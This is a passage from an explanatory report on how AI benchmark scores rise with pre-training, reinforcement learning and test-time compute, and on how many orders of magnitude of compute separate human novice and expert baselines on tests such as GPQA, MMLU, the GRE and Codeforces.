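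They also looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a maths competition, by checking whether models released after the competition scored higher on it than their results on an older maths test would predict. Across 90 models, the difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so modest contamination remains possible.

### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

Some abilities seem to appear all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argues that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If this is right, scores on these skills would rise over almost no range of training compute, and researchers could not estimate in advance where the rise would come.

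Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in benchmark scores come from researchers' choice of metric. Their best-known example is addition. If models get credit only when every digit is right, scores stay near zero as the models get larger, then rise sharply. According to Quanta Magazine, when they scored each digit separately, larger models got steadily more digits right.

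Suppose the chance p of getting each digit right follows the sigmoid formula with k = 1, so it rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4 OOMs. If a ten-digit answer counts only when all its digits are right, and errors are independent, the score is p^10. A model that gets half the digits right scores 0.1%. The score reaches 10% when p is 0.794 and 90% when p is 0.990, a width of 3.2 OOMs. Longer answers would not reduce the width below about 3.1 OOMs. All-or-nothing scoring therefore narrows this curve by less than a third. Its main effect is to delay the rise, by about 3.5 OOMs at the 10% mark, and to hide earlier progress.

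Critics replied that smoother metrics can show progress where there is none. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives the options. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the same one has an average error of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% has half that error, 0.75, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. A later review, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), quotes the 2024 paper's conclusion that abilities emerge when pre-training loss reaches a tipping point, and that continuous metrics do not remove this tipping point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script among the tasks where performance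 still jumps.

The wrong options in multiple-choice tests also make scores hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% once they compared the correct answer's probability with those of the other options. Converting to accuracy weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score instead did not solve the problem. A model can assign more probability to the right answer and still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen faster.

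Testing too few models can also make a smooth curve look like a jump. If k is 4, the width is 1.1 OOMs, so a model family whose sizes are an OOM apart will cross most of the rise in one step. Ruan and colleagues used many more models and found that scores on four tasks previously considered emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, follow smooth sigmoids that are steep but have a measurable width.

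### Models from different years

A graph that mixes old and new models exaggerates the effect of compute, because part of the gain comes from better algorithms and data. Suppose that training compute grows by h OOMs a year and that better methods are worth another g OOMs a year. If every model is the largest of its year, then

observed slope = true slope × (h + g) / h

If compute grows fourfold (h = 0.60) and efficiency threefold (g = 0.48), the observed slope is too steep by a factor of 1.8. The 12 points per OOM on GPQA Diamond would fall to 6.7, and the width would grow from 6.9 to 12.3 OOMs. These rates are illustrative, and the effect is weaker in Epoch AI's data, which include small recent models.

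Comparing models from the same family and month gives a rough check on the overall trend. Llama 3-70B used 11 times as much compute as Llama 3-8B and scored 38% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 30%, a gain of 8 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute. From Llama 3.1-70B to Llama 3.1-405B, the gain was about 9 points per OOM. On MATH Level 5, the gains for these pairs were 13 and 9 points per OOM, compared with 17 in the mixed data. All four gains are smaller than in the mixed data, as expected, but the GPQA scores have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, so slopes from single pairs are very uncertain.

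Models trained with equal compute can score very differently. Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, scored 22% on MATH Level 5. Qwen2.5-72B, released five months later with nearly the same training compute, scored 58%. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, Llama would have needed over 100 times as much compute to close that gap. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These estimates hold model size fixed but not compute, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

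Part of the apparent progress comes from training on the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination, since developers can use what they know about a test without training on its questions. To remove the advantage, they gave every model the same task-related training before testing it. Old and new models then followed the same curve of MMLU accuracy against compute, although newer models had seemed to use compute more efficiently before the adjustment. Accuracy also began to rise at a much smaller scale, and most of the sudden jumps disappeared, including some that the choice of metric could not explain.

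The same caution applies to very high scores. Suppose a model released two years after Llama 3.1-405B scored 96% on GPQA Diamond. On the curve with k = 0.64, going from Llama 3.1-405B's 51% to 96% would take about 5.5 OOMs, or 300,000 times as much pre-training compute. Even with k = 1.0, it would take about 3,000 times as much. At fourfold growth a year, training compute would have risen only 16-fold in those two years, so the score couldn't come from pre-training compute alone. Better algorithms and data, training on reasoning problems and test-time compute can also raise scores. In 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 70% in Epoch AI's tests, while the best models without reasoning training scored 58%. Epoch AI left o1 out of its trend because it had no estimate of the model's training compute.

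## Placing novices and experts on language model curves

To calculate a compute width from a benchmark curve, researchers also need human scores on the same test. They give the test to a group of novices and a group of experts, then find the training compute at which the models' fitted curve reaches each group's score. The width is the ratio of these two amounts.

Where the curve is close to a straight line, the calculation is short:

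W ≈ (expert score − novice score) / slope

On a sigmoid, let p be the share of the rise from floor to ceiling that each group has completed. Then

W = [ln(p_expert / (1 − p_expert)) − ln(p_novice / (1 − p_novice))] / k

### Experts and non-experts on GPQA

On GPQA, people who held or were pursuing a PhD in a question's field scored 65%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent an average of over 30 minutes per question.

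At about 12 points per OOM, the gap between non-experts (34%) and experts (65%) is (65 − 34) / 12 ≈ 2.6 OOMs of training compute, a factor of about 380. If a line with this slope passes through Llama 3.1-405B (51% with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP), models reach the non-experts' score at 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the experts' at 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The second figure is an extrapolation beyond the models in Epoch AI's data.

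The table shows how the width changes with the expert score when the non-expert score is held at 34%. It uses the two values of k from the earlier GPQA Diamond calculation.

| Expert score | Straight line | Sigmoid, k = 0.64 | Sigmoid, k = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 OOMs | 2.9 OOMs | 1.9 OOMs |
| 65% | 2.6 OOMs | 3.3 OOMs | 2.1 OOMs |
| 70% | 3.0 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs |
| 75% | 3.4 OOMs | 4.2 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs |

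On the straight line, changing the expert score by five percentage points changes the width of the novice-to-expert range by about 0.4 OOMs, or a factor of 2.6 in compute. A change of this size is realistic, since discounting the errors that experts identified in retrospect raises their score from 65% to 74%.

The range is more sensitive to the novice score than to the expert score because the novice score is close to the 25% that a model gets by guessing. With k = 0.64 and experts at 65%, lowering the non-experts' score from 34% to 29% widens the range from 3.3 to 4.7 OOMs, and lowering it to 25% would make the range infinite.

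### The selection of Diamond questions

These calculations mix two sets of questions. The human scores are for the wider GPQA collection, while the slope is for Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPQA's creators chose that subset based on how people had answered. According to Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, a question qualified only if the expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did.

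Reusing the validators' answers as a human baseline for Diamond would therefore exaggerate the gap. Applied strictly, the rule gives the experts 100% by construction and lowers the non-experts' score. If each non-expert has a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, the chance that at most one of three succeeds is 0.66³ + 3 × 0.34 × 0.66² ≈ 0.73. On the questions that pass this filter, the non-experts' recorded score is about 20%, although a new group of equally able people would still score 34%. That 20% is below the score expected from guessing, so the fitted curve never crosses it.

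Recruiting a new group of experts avoids this problem. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report reproduced in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* test gives an expert baseline of 69.7% but credits it to "the paper", which suggests that the origin of a human score is easily lost.

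With experts at 69.7% and non-experts at 34%, the straight line gives a gap of 3.0 OOMs. The true gap on Diamond is probably larger. OpenAI's comparison has no matching group of non-experts, who would probably score below 34% because Diamond leaves out many of the questions they can answer.

Errors in the answer key matter less at these scores. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) marked seven Diamond questions as unreliable after experts rechecked the answers and disagreed with the question writers on some of them. With k = 0.64, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 96.5% to allow for all seven questions increases the sigmoid width only from 3.3 to 3.4 OOMs. The errors matter far more near the top of the scale, where the best model on Vals AI's list on 1 September 2026 scored 95.45%, or nine wrong answers out of 198.

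### MMLU

MMLU also has two human scores, one measured and one estimated. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, report that unspecialised workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%, and they estimate expert level at 89.8%. They based the estimate on 95th-percentile scores for exams with published results, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing questions, and on educated guesses for the other subjects.

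The three models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* scored 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3% on MMLU. Training compute grew from about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the smallest to 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest, or 1.72 OOMs. A sigmoid from 25% to 100% fitted through the smallest and largest models has k ≈ 0.71 and puts the novice and expert scores 5.3 OOMs apart. Because the expert score is close to the ceiling, raising it by five points changes this width more than lowering it by five. An expert score of 94.8% would give 6.4 OOMs, and 84.8% would give 4.7.

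The sigmoid fit is doubtful at the novice end, where it puts the crowdworkers' score at about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored only 26%, while the 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9%. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* likewise finds that MMLU accuracy stays around 25% until pre-training loss falls below 2.2. Better data since GPT-3 may have lowered the compute needed, but the real curve probably starts flatter than the sigmoid and, once it begins to rise, is steeper at first.

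A rougher calculation uses the GPT-3 slope for the bottom of the range. If both GPT-3 models trained on the same amount of text, their compute differed by 1.13 OOMs and accuracy rose by about 16 points per OOM. At that rate, going from 34.5% to 69.4% takes 2.2 OOMs. The Llama models cover the range from 69.4% to 87.3% in 1.7 OOMs. Going from there to 89.8% takes another 0.5 OOMs at the slope between the two largest Llama models, which brings the total to 4.4 OOMs.

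The Llama models are also imperfect for this purpose. Meta trained the smaller ones for much longer than is compute-optimal, so a larger model trained on less data could reach the same scores with less compute. This makes the range look too narrow. Meta also used the largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which raises their scores relative to their training compute and makes the range look too wide.

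### Percentiles on the GRE

Exams designed for people provide a much larger human sample. ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* (2025) covers more than 900,000 people who took the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Its percentiles can be matched with the scores that Meta reports for the Llama models:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Verbal score and percentile | Quantitative score and percentile |
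|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 149, 34th | 152, 29th |
| 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 166, 96th | 158, 45th |
| 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 166, 96th | 162, 57th |

In the verbal part, an 11-fold increase in compute took the models from below the median applicant to the top 4%. In the quantitative part, a 53-fold increase took them only from the 29th percentile to the 57th.

The range from the 10th percentile to the 91st therefore spans much more compute in the quantitative part than in the verbal part. It covers scores from 140 to 163 in the verbal part and from 144 to 170 in the quantitative part. At the average slope from the smallest to the largest model, crossing it takes 2.3 OOMs of training compute for verbal skill and 4.5 for quantitative skill. Using only the slope between the 8B and 70B models, where all the verbal gain occurred, reduces the verbal estimate to 1.4 OOMs.

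Meta used only two official practice tests and left out questions with images, so a few answers could change these results noticeably. The GRE also can't identify champions, because 9% of test-takers get a perfect score of 170 on the quantitative section. Its lowest scorers aren't typical novices either, since they are applying to graduate school.

### The quality of human baselines

Benchmark creators usually test far fewer people than ETS does. Even an unbiased expert baseline has a standard error of 3.3 points if it uses one answer to each of Diamond's 198 questions and accuracy is near 70%. The 95% interval is about ±6.4 points, or ±0.5 OOMs at 12 points per OOM. Differences between individual experts add more uncertainty.

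Recruitment can introduce a larger error. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%, and those who didn't scored 69.0%. Local student annotators scored 80.8%. A researcher who relied on the crowdworkers' own descriptions would conclude that there is no gap between novices and experts. The paper attributes this result to the recruitment platform, which probably didn't make clear that "expertise" meant linguistics. It also warns that crowdworkers may not pay attention, a risk that pay and working conditions can affect.

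GPQA's non-experts had web access and plenty of time, whereas a model in a standard test answers without searching. Their 34% is better described as the score of capable outsiders with a search engine than as a true novice baseline. If people without the web scored close to 25%, that baseline would fall on the flat part of the curve.

GPQA's experts also answer only questions in their own field, while a model answers all of them, so the 65% is the score of a team of specialists. If a third of the questions came from each of biology, chemistry and physics, one specialist who answered everything would be expected to score about (65 + 34 + 34) / 3 ≈ 44%. The width from non-expert to a single specialist would then be 0.9 OOMs, compared with 2.6 for the team. MMLU's expert score has the same problem to a greater degree, since nobody is at the 95th percentile in medicine, law and 55 other subjects.

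A reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), addresses several of these problems. It asks developers who use a human baseline to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the testing conditions, including which resources people could use and any differences from the model's test. Those without a baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. A companion paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared reports on three frontier models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. Samples could still be small under the standard, but readers could see which group of people a score describes.

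Model scores are also uncertain. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, matching the experts' score on the wider set. Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points, and attributes the difference to evaluation settings. A 10-point difference corresponds to about 0.8 OOMs at the usual slope, so the choice of prompt and settings can matter as much as the choice of experts.

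### Equal scores, different skills

A model and a person with the same score may answer very different questions correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 model scored 47.4% in college medicine and 35.0% in college mathematics, but only 29.9% in elementary mathematics, which people normally learn first. The model could complete a sentence listing the order of arithmetic operations but didn't reliably apply that order in a calculation.

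GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, well above the crowdworkers' 34.5%, but it scored close to guessing in elementary mathematics, where most adults would probably do much better. The curve had passed the novices' average even though the model still lacked some of a novice's skills.

The mix of questions can also affect whether a model scores above experts. According to OpenAI, o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond when it gave one answer per question, compared with 69.7% for the recruited experts. It scored 92.8% in physics but 64.7% in chemistry, so adding enough chemistry questions to the test would have brought its score below 69.7%. OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't mean o1 is more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects.

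The 2.6 OOMs on GPQA therefore measure the increase in training compute between two average scores. Treating them as the distance between two levels of human skill also assumes that models improve on questions in roughly the same order as people do. Separate curves for each subject would require a weaker assumption, but researchers would also need novice and expert scores for each subject.

### Task length as a human anchor

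Some researchers compare models with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed people on a set of tasks and estimated, for each model, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An informal comparison of these lengths with Epoch AI's compute estimates found that

task length ∝ C^0.694

Ten times as much training compute therefore goes with tasks about five times as long. Eight-hour tasks are 480 times as long as one-minute tasks, so going from one to the other on this line takes log10(480) / 0.694 ≈ 3.9 OOMs of training compute.

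The line reflects better methods as well as more compute, as the person who fitted it acknowledged. For example, Qwen2-72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks. A fit to only four GPT models gave an exponent of 0.509, or tasks 3.2 times as long for each tenfold increase in compute, which widens the same range to 5.3 OOMs. If the illustrative growth rates used earlier for compute and efficiency also applied here, the exponent of 0.694 would fall to about 0.39 and the range would widen to 7.0 OOMs.

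Commenters also noted that METR had selected models near the frontier, which partly explains why task length followed release date more closely than compute. Compute-optimal models of many sizes might show a clearer relationship with compute. One commenter argued that data relevant to the tasks drives the improvement and that compute mainly makes it possible to use more of that data. Others objected to adding reinforcement learning and pre-training compute together, since nobody knows how the best ratio between them changes with scale. The person who made the comparison later stopped considering it relevant, because reasoning models had sped up the growth in task length and there were no reliable compute estimates for recent closed models.

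Even a reliable fit would not give the width of the novice-to-expert range, because task length measures how long a job takes, not how much skill it requires. Eight hours of data entry can require little training, while a specialist may take one minute to make a diagnosis that a novice could not. The same skilled person can often complete both the shortest and the longest tasks in a set, so neither end of the scale corresponds to a novice. To add novices, researchers would have to give them the same tasks and measure the task length at which they, too, succeed half the time.

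## The human range in reinforcement learning compute

The language model curves so far are mostly based on pre-training compute. Developers later train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Compute for this stage can grow a hundredfold while total training compute only doubles, so the same range of human skill could span 2 OOMs of reinforcement learning compute but only 0.3 OOMs of total training compute.

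### How developers make a reasoning model

Developers start with a pre-trained model and usually fine-tune it on some worked solutions. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of copying text. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 48 maths problems, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before each final answer.
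2. A program checks the answers and gives 1 for a correct one and −1 for a wrong one.
3. The program subtracts the average score for the problem from each solution's score. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is −0.5, so the right ones get 1.5 and the wrong ones −0.5.
4. An optimiser makes the tokens in above-average solutions more probable and those in below-average solutions less probable.
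5. The updated model attempts the next problems.

If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. As in self-play, most of the compute goes into producing attempts. A typical run used 64 of its 80 GPUs to generate solutions and the other 16 to update the model.

### RL compute and total compute

Let P be the pre-training compute and R the RL compute. The range then has two widths:

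W_RL = log10(R_champion / R_novice)

W_total = log10((P + R_champion) / (P + R_novice))

Suppose that RL starts at 1% of the total, with 99 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for RL:

| RL compute | Total compute | Growth in RL | Growth in total | Growth in total (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 109 | 10× | 1.09× | 0.04 |
| 100 | 199 | 100× | 2× | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 1,000× | 11× | 1.04 |
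| 10,000 | 10,099 | 10,000× | 101× | 2.00 |

The first hundredfold increase in RL compute doubles total training compute, but the next multiplies it by about 50. Crossing a range early in the growth of RL therefore adds little to the total, while crossing an equally wide range later could require more compute than developers can afford. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. A hundredfold increase in RL compute from there would multiply the total by 4.6.

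W_RL also depends on the pre-trained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models after equal amounts of RL and finds that pre-training loss strongly predicts their scores, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. If a novice-level model needs no RL, W_RL is infinite, but W_total is still well defined.

### Ord's comparison of two slopes

OpenAI introduced o1 with two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME maths competition, one against RL compute and the other against test-time compute. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares their slopes. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both axes are logarithmic and seem to cover about two orders of magnitude. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with RL compute.

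The slope for RL compute is about half as steep as the slope for test-time compute, so RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Ord concludes that 10 times more RL compute improves performance about as much as 3 times more test-time compute, and that 10,000 times more RL compute improves it about as much as 100 times more test-time compute.

A sigmoid gives nearly the same result as Ord's straight lines. If accuracy rises from 33% to 66% over 2 OOMs, then k ≈ 0.69, so going from 20% to 80% takes 2 × ln 4 / 0.69 ≈ 4.0 OOMs of RL. Ord also checked a chart from the launch of OpenAI's o3, in which accuracy rises from 26% to 88% over about 4 OOMs. A sigmoid through those points goes from 20% to 80% in 3.7 OOMs. However, neither 20% nor 80% is a human baseline.

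Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pre-training. He assumes that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more test-time compute, based partly on Jones's Hex experiments. Jones, however, found that 10 times more training was worth about 15 times more test-time compute. At that rate, 100 times more training would be worth about 225 times more test-time compute, and RL compute would have to grow about 50,000-fold.

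### Objections and replies

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord reads his slopes from a few points on unlabelled axes. It adds that the slope could have improved since, because OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total. It cites the study by Khatri and colleagues, in which the best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older method, though the study used much less compute than o1 or o3 did.

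Ord had linked the poor scaling to how little information RL provides, since the model may get only a right-or-wrong signal after thousands of tokens. In *How well does RL scale* (2025), a LessWrong discussion of his essay, a commenter replied that a constant inefficiency would shift the curve along a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit and suggested that growing answer length could account for part of the effect. While DeepSeek trained its R1 model, answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows as the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If skill rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope.

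The commenter accepted the calculation and noted that developers could control answer length. They guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, far less than Ord's figure of a million times.

Another participant in *How well does RL scale* argued that Ord had missed the main purpose of RL, which is to raise the plateau a model reaches as it thinks for longer. The participant doubted that a version of xAI's reasoning model Grok 4 with only pre-training could match the finished model, even with 100 times more test-time compute. Ord replied that RL does let models use longer reasoning productively, and that most of its benefit comes this way. Developers therefore pay for RL once, during training, and for the longer reasoning each time someone uses the model.

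The exchange leaves the 10-to-3 ratio as a plausible reading of OpenAI's charts around 2024 and 2025, but a weak basis for later models.

### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues published the numbers that OpenAI's charts lack. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Every 100 training steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 maths problems that they had kept out of training. They combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL and used it for a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the results with

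pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is RL compute in GPU-hours, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain is achieved, and B determines the steepness of the curve. The formula is the sigmoid used earlier for benchmarks, with k = 2.303 × B, so going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 1.91 / B OOMs. The last column of the table is calculated from B.

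| Run | Ceiling A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) | 10-to-90 width (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 61% | 1.92 | 2,542 | 1.0 |
| Longer answers | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 | 1.0 |
| Larger batches | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 | 1.1 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71% | 1.65 | 4,242 | 1.2 |
| Maths and code training, code score | 61.5% | 1.09 | 1,675 | 1.8 |

These widths are much smaller than the 4 OOMs from OpenAI's charts, partly because each covers only the gain that a fixed model makes before it levels off, as in the single runs of AlphaGo Zero. The lower end is also uncertain, because 10% of the gain in the standard run corresponds to about 800 GPU-hours, and the fits generally leave out the first 1,500, when scores rise in a different pattern.

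A human champion who solved 65% of these problems would score above the standard run's ceiling, so the width of the human range would be undefined. Khatri and colleagues found that most changes to the method mainly affect how fast the model approaches its ceiling, but some raise the ceiling. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

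A higher performance ceiling can narrow the human range even when training is slower. Suppose the model starts at 30%, a novice scores 40% and a champion scores 60%. The standard run reaches novice level after about 1,700 GPU-hours and champion level after about 15,000, a range of 0.9 OOMs. With larger batches, the figures are about 6,400 and 33,000 GPU-hours, so the range narrows to 0.7 OOMs.

GPU-hours are an imperfect unit because part of ScaleRL's advantage comes from keeping GPUs busy, which reduces GPU-hours without reducing the arithmetic per solution. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* therefore counts FLOP. How the compute is divided also matters. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds RL compute roughly constant while varying how much goes to model size, search, learning and feedback on the answers.

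The fitted curve predicted long runs well. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, it closely matched the scores up to 100,000, whereas a power law fitted to the same data wrongly put the ceiling at 100%. Later work suggests such predictions are less dependable in other settings. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both S-shaped and straight-line fits and found that their reliability varied with the training problems and the subject tested.

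### Competitive programming

Codeforces, a programming contest website, gives participants ratings similar to Elo. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) simulated 12 contests held after its models' training data ended. It ranked each model against the human entrants and calculated the rating that best explained those ranks. A model could submit ten solutions per problem. Because speed also earns points, o3 was given the median score of people who had solved the problem with the same number of failed attempts.

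| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with more RL on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting solutions that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with its full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2724 | 99.8th |

Khatri and colleagues, citing OpenAI, report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. The rating rose from 1,673 to 2,724, a gain of 1,051 points. If the increase in compute was exactly tenfold and caused the whole gain, the slope is 1,051 points per order of magnitude. GPT-4o's level is 1,916 points below o3's. At that slope, the range corresponds to 1,916 / 1,051 ≈ 1.8 orders of magnitude of RL compute, a factor of about 67.

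This is probably an underestimate, because compute may have grown by well over tenfold and o3 also used test-time compute to choose among many solutions. The selection strategy gave o1-ioi 407 points without further training. The table shows how the estimate changes if compute grew thirtyfold, if 407 points of o3's gain came from selection, or if both are true.

| Growth in RL, o1 to o3 | Points due to RL | Points per OOM | Width in RL compute (OOMs) |
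|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1,051 | 1,051 | 1.8 |
| 30× | 1,051 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 10× | 644 | 644 | 3.0 |
| 30× | 644 | 436 | 4.4 |

All four estimates extend the slope between o1 and o3 down to the level of GPT-4o, where nobody has measured it. They also leave out other changes between the models, such as better data.

The range is much narrower when measured in total compute. Ord supposes, for illustration, that RL added 1% to o1's pre-training compute and 10% to o3's. Crossing the 1.8 OOMs of RL compute would then increase total compute by only about 10%, or 0.04 OOMs. If o3's RL had instead used as much compute as its pre-training, the total would have nearly doubled, an increase of 0.3 OOMs.

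OpenAI's paper gives no figures for the pre-training, RL or test-time compute of any of these systems, so the only compute figure in the calculation is the tenfold step, which is a ratio. The human endpoints are also imperfect. The percentiles refer to active Codeforces participants, so someone at the 11th percentile can already program. o3 would have ranked among the top 200 active participants, but the best people still solved noticeably more problems.

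### Longer reasoning with training unchanged

A model can move up the human range without further training if it reasons for longer or makes more attempts. The three o1-ioi ratings come from the same trained model, which gained 407 points, rising from the 93rd percentile to the 98th, through better selection among its solutions. At 1,051 points per order of magnitude of RL compute, achieving the same gain through training would have taken about 2.4 times as much RL compute.

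As with the Hex agents, unequal test-time compute distorts the measured width of the human range. By Ord's rule, if a champion-level model writes ten times as many tokens per problem as a novice-level one, the range looks 2 OOMs too narrow. This can happen even within a single training run if answers get longer during training, as R1's did.

The ability to recognise a good answer limits the exchange. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students, o1-ioi generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem but could submit only 50 per problem, the same limit as for human contestants. It scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile, compared with 156 when the 50 submissions were chosen at random. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. It had generated many of the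 solutions it needed but hadn't selected them under the 50-submission limit.

Some problems also stay out of reach however many attempts the model makes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of N succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem on 0.3% of attempts has a 3% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 1,000. If its success rate is zero, more attempts don't help. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3 failed all 1,162 attempts on each of 23 of the 102 contest problems, 18 of which were rated 3000 or more. It may have had a small chance of solving some of these, since 1,162 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 400.

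RL can make rare solutions more likely or less likely. In most of the cases Cheng and colleagues examined, especially in maths, RL improved the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. This is probably partly because the trained model uses fewer strategies, an average of 2.7 per question instead of 3.2. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, RL raised both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. A pre-trained model with many attempts and a perfect checker can therefore sometimes outperform its RL-trained version, but on other tasks RL gives the model solutions that it would not easily have found with more attempts.

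Epoch AI likewise notes that models have learned some tasks through RL that no amount of test-time compute had let them do before. For tasks that a model can already do sometimes, Epoch agrees with Ord that adding test-time compute is often more efficient than adding RL. Test-time compute has to be paid for with every answer, but the price of reaching a given level of performance has been falling roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the 10-fold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

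## What better algorithms do to the width

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The gain is relative to a reference method, so a model's effective compute is the training compute the reference method would need to match the model's performance. If a new method reaches the same score with a third of the FLOP, a developer who adopts it on an unchanged budget triples their effective compute. Epoch AI counts gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

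Suppose a new method divides the compute needed for novice level by f_novice and the compute needed for champion level by f_champion. Then

W_new = W_old − log10(f_champion / f_novice)

If better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach both novice and champion level by a factor of 3, the whole curve of performance against log compute shifts left by 0.48 OOMs and the width stays the same. If the factor is 3 at novice level and 30 at champion level, the curve gets steeper and the width shrinks by one OOM.

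Better algorithms can also increase the width. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps models trained with little compute, but that with enough compute, not filtering at all is best. A method like that reduces the compute needed to reach novice level but not champion level.

### From LSTMs to transformers

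The best-studied change of slope comes from switching from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sequence one step at a time, updating a memory as it goes. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, can access all the earlier steps directly.

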